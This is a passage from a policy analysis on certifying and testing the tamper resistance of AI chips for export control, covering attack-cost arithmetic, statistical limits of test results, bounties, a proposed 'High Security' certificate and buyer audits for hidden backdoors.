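| Time from alteration to alarm | One month | One day | Immediate, with automatic disablement |
| False alarms per chip per year | 1%, if an alarm only erases keys | 1%, if an alarm only erases keys | 0.25%, if an alarm destroys the chip |

Suppose an auditor checks 30 random chips a year and has a one-in-ten chance of recognising an altered one. A firm that alters 100 chips then has a 3% chance of being caught. If it would lose $1 billion in business when caught, its expected loss is $30 million. At $30,000 a chip, unlocking them would bring in at most $3 million. Ordinary seals and a modest audit would therefore deter this firm, as long as the audit can detect that kind of alteration at all. The exporter would also have to control resale, because the next owner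 may have much less to lose.

A buyer in a country with high diversion risk may be a shell company. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Such a buyer has little to fear from losing future business, so the exporter needs fast location alarms, keys that cost more to copy than the chip is worth, and a register for detecting chips that are never switched on.

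For the hostile state, the table uses the $1 billion budget assumed in the embedded off-switch design for unlocking 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip. At the laboratory costs in the earlier break-even examples, that pays for about 250 hours of work on each chip. A state with an urgent military purpose might spend more. Without an estimate of a state's cost per device, nobody can yet say whether any product meets this requirement.

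### A test programme

The programme should begin with an open review of the design, because reviewers can find some class breaks before any chips are made. Petrie and Aarne want the processor that enforces the rules to be open source, and estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, for the most critical parts, but doubt that anyone could prove this for every component under all conditions.

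Independent teams should then attack the hardware with full access to the documentation, because a design that resists them doesn't depend on secrecy. A second group could attack it without the documents, and comparing the results would show how much protection secrecy adds. O'Gara and colleagues also want teams to retest existing components, since these were designed with other attackers in mind. If a chip maker won't cooperate, researchers could first try some defences on reconfigurable chips, but those results would not show how well the defences work with an AI chip's heat and packaging.

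#### Timed attacks on production samples

For timed attacks, the organisers should take chips from ordinary stock, so that the maker can't supply specially prepared ones. The attacking team should record the hours spent, the equipment used and the chips ruined in each attempt. It should also attack enough chips to show how quickly the work gets easier with practice.

Suppose the first successful alteration takes 400 hours and the time falls by 20% each time the number of chips doubles. The 16th chip would take about 164 hours and the 1,000th about 43. A laboratory that stopped after one chip would report that the attack was far too slow to be worthwhile, but a state altering thousands of chips would bring the time down to roughly the level at which the attack was worthwhile in the earlier example. The 20% figure is an assumption, which the test is meant to replace with a measurement.

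There is some evidence that workshops can do repetitive work on graphics cards at scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer cards for AI data centres. Rebuilding a card is much easier than editing a circuit, but these operations show that the amount of labour required may not be enough by itself to stop an organised buyer.

#### What a run of failed attacks proves

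Suppose a team attacks 30 chips and never manages to defeat the protection undetected. This doesn't show that the chance of an undetected breach is zero. If the true chance on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no undetected breach in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the largest plausible p is the value that makes this expression equal 0.05. For 30 attempts, it is 9.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n attempts with no breach, or 10% for 30 attempts. It works well for about 30 attempts or more.

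| Independent attempts with no undetected breach | Highest breach rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

How much a 10% success rate matters depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer trying to unlock 10,000 chips would set off about 9,000 alarms. A buyer who needed only one shared secret would fail about nine times on average before succeeding, and could report the failures as false alarms.

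The attempts also have to be comparable and independent. If three teams each attack ten chips, and each team's method works either on all ten or on none, the test produces three independent results instead of 30, and the upper limit is 63%. Testers should therefore report the number of teams and methods as well as the number of chips.

Even 300 independent failed attacks would be evidence only about attackers like those in the test. A state with better instruments, more time or a stolen circuit layout might succeed every time. More attempts by university teams would not test this, so the programme also needs teams with a state's equipment. If each attempt required $15,800 of laboratory work, as in the earlier 40-hour example, and ruined a $30,000 chip, 300 attempts would cost about $14 million. An industry whose customers buy chips by the hundred thousand could afford that.

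#### Bounties and trial deployments

A public bounty would attract attackers the organisers had not thought to hire. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale, as a first step that needs no new hardware. It also recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, run attack teams and continuing bounty programmes.

No bounty could match what a determined buyer would pay. If a method unlocked 10,000 chips at a cost of $2,000 each, it would be worth up to $280 million to the buyer. A bounty mainly attracts people who would not sell to such a buyer. An unclaimed bounty is also weak evidence of security, because nobody knows how many people tried or how hard, and the rule of three requires a count of the attempts.

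Trial deployments can measure what a laboratory can't, especially false alarms during repairs, heat waves and power failures. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 1,200 chip-years without a false alarm to show that a system causes fewer than one per 400 chips a year. That could mean running 1,200 chips for one year or 4,800 for three months, though the shorter trial might miss the hottest part of the year. An allied cloud company would be a suitable host. During the trial, the system should only record when it would have triggered, so that a false alarm doesn't destroy any chips.

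#### Practising for a site that goes dark

The exporter's staff also need testing. An organiser could run exercises at a cooperating data centre without telling the people who monitor it. In some, reports would stop for a harmless reason, such as a disconnected cable. In others, they would stop because technicians had moved some chips. Reports could also keep arriving from a second computer that signs them with copied keys, which would test whether the exporter relies too heavily on missing reports to detect problems.

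The organiser would record how long the staff took to notice the problem, contact the operator and get an inspector inside, and whether they identified the cause correctly. Even if the staff caught all ten staged violations, they might still miss up to 26% of similar ones.

Nvidia could begin such exercises soon. It has said it will check customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Visits to cooperative customers would not test what happens when an operator refuses entry, so the exercise should include a simulated refusal and require officials to decide by a deadline which deliveries and services to stop.

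#### Testing again

Test results become less reliable as attack methods improve. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. The standard could require new test attacks every year, and whenever someone publishes a method that might work on a certified chip. Until the new results arrive, the exporter could shorten licences or inspect more often.

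New chip generations help if the maker corrects old flaws, because attackers must then start again. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend using several designs, so that one break affects only some of the chips. The laboratory would have to attack each design separately, which would multiply the cost of testing. Testing five designs 30 times each would take 150 attempts, and the limit for each design would still be about 10%.

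### Who could test credibly

Burga would make chip makers responsible for proving that their security works, because the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the money and staff to test it. The Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would help the Bureau judge the results. This division of work is practical, and the makers know their products best. But they lose sales if a product fails, and a laboratory that depends on them for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The makers could instead pay into a common fund, and the government could choose the laboratories and the samples.

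Government laboratories may be the only ones able to imitate a state's attack. But they have a conflict of interest, because an intelligence agency that finds a flaw might want to keep it secret for later use. The standard should therefore require government testers to report every flaw to the chip's maker by a fixed date, though foreign buyers may still suspect that the testers have withheld some.

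University teams would be more credible to those buyers, particularly if they came from several countries and could publish their results. They could report the number of attempts, the hours and the equipment used, but withhold instructions for the attack until the maker had repaired the flaw. An exporter also needs government teams, whose results would persuade fewer people but give better evidence about attacks by states.

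### The "High Security" certificate

The most detailed proposal for linking exports to tamper resistance comes from Burga, who wrote it for a policy collection while at the Institute for Progress. Under the country tiers that the United States introduced in January 2025, one licence exception let a company in a middle-tier country receive up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in less trusted countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips held a new "High Security" certificate. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build in tamper resistance, at no cost to the government.

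Burga points to a precedent from 2016, when the Bureau exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Large cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise this to customers. The comparison is limited because a company encrypting its own data wants the encryption to work, while the buyer of a certified chip may want the chip's protection to fail.

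Under the draft rule, a maker would apply for a certificate for each chip model. The chip would have to become much less useful for forbidden work, or let officials verify regularly, for instance every month, that it had not moved to a forbidden destination, or do both. Its protection would have to be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and slow or expensive to defeat. The draft suggests, for example, that an attacker's time or costs should rise in proportion to the number of chips. Exporters would have to report successful tampering immediately, and the Bureau could revoke the certificate.

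The proportional-cost example is the best part of the draft, because protection open to a pure class break would fail it. But the draft doesn't specify how large the cost must be. Protection that took $2,000 of work per chip to defeat would qualify, and in the earlier break-even examples that barely deterred anyone. Monthly checks would be slow, since 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations between checks. The draft also accepts tamper evidence without requiring anyone to inspect the chips.

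Burga defends the lack of precise figures by arguing that officials can't write detailed specifications for technology that doesn't exist yet. That is a better reason to let makers choose the mechanism than to leave the result undefined, because the Bureau could set a minimum cost of tampering per chip and let each maker decide how to reach it. A published figure would also make it harder for a company to lobby for a lower standard.

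The original proposal tightened the limit for unprotected chips and kept the old limit for certified ones, so even if the protection had proved worthless, the controls would have been no looser than before. A failed certificate could do more harm if a government uses certificates to permit sales it would otherwise refuse. Revocation would then stop new shipments but would not remove the chips already delivered.

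The country tiers were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce formally rescinded in November 2026, so the certificate would need a new legal basis. One possibility is the licences that Commerce now requires for data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Burga would not use the certificate to justify exports to China or Russia, because a motivated state might bypass any of the mechanisms.

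### What buyers must be able to check

Buyers have their own reasons to distrust the hardware. When China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors, it also asked about location features, according to TRT World. Petrie and Aarne think a state might hide a backdoor in such hardware to sabotage AI chips, either openly at a chosen moment or by introducing errors too subtle to trace. A buyer can't rule this out just because the seller denies it.

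Software is the easiest part to check. A buyer can record everything a location program sends, and can interpret it if the messages have a short, published format. For licences, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, so a licence could enter the data centre without anything leaving. This would work with licences based on a counter, but not with location checks or licences that answer a random number from the chip, because both require the chip to send data out.

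A buyer also needs to know who can stop the chips. The design could include a slower basic mode that nobody can revoke, so that a dispute would not completely shut down a hospital's computers. Petrie and Aarne point out that the exporter loses most of its control if the basic mode is too fast, and that the maker can't repair a flaw in it without the buyer's cooperation.

Checking the silicon is much harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as probably the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for this purpose. Even with a published design, the buyer has to confirm that the factory added nothing to it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity of modern chips, which makes attacks harder, also makes hidden circuits harder to find.

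The buyer could choose chips at random and have a laboratory compare them with the published design. If 30 chips matched, up to about 10% of the shipment could still be different, and the test would probably miss a backdoor in a few chips meant for one customer. The exporter would also worry that a buyer allowed to take chips apart could practise an attack on them. Engineers from both sides could instead examine the samples together at a laboratory in a third country and destroy them afterwards. The buyer could still practise on other chips it owned, but the audit would not give it any extra ones.

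The sealed enclosures and secret sensor settings that hinder attackers also make it harder for an honest buyer to inspect the chip, though less so if only the settings specific to each device are secret. For a location check that runs in software, the buyer may need to inspect little more than a program and its network traffic. For a chip that can destroy itself, the buyer would also have to examine the sensors, the trigger and the circuits that connect them. An audit could show that the chip had no hidden off-switch, but a buyer might still refuse a chip with an off-switch that the exporter had fully documented.
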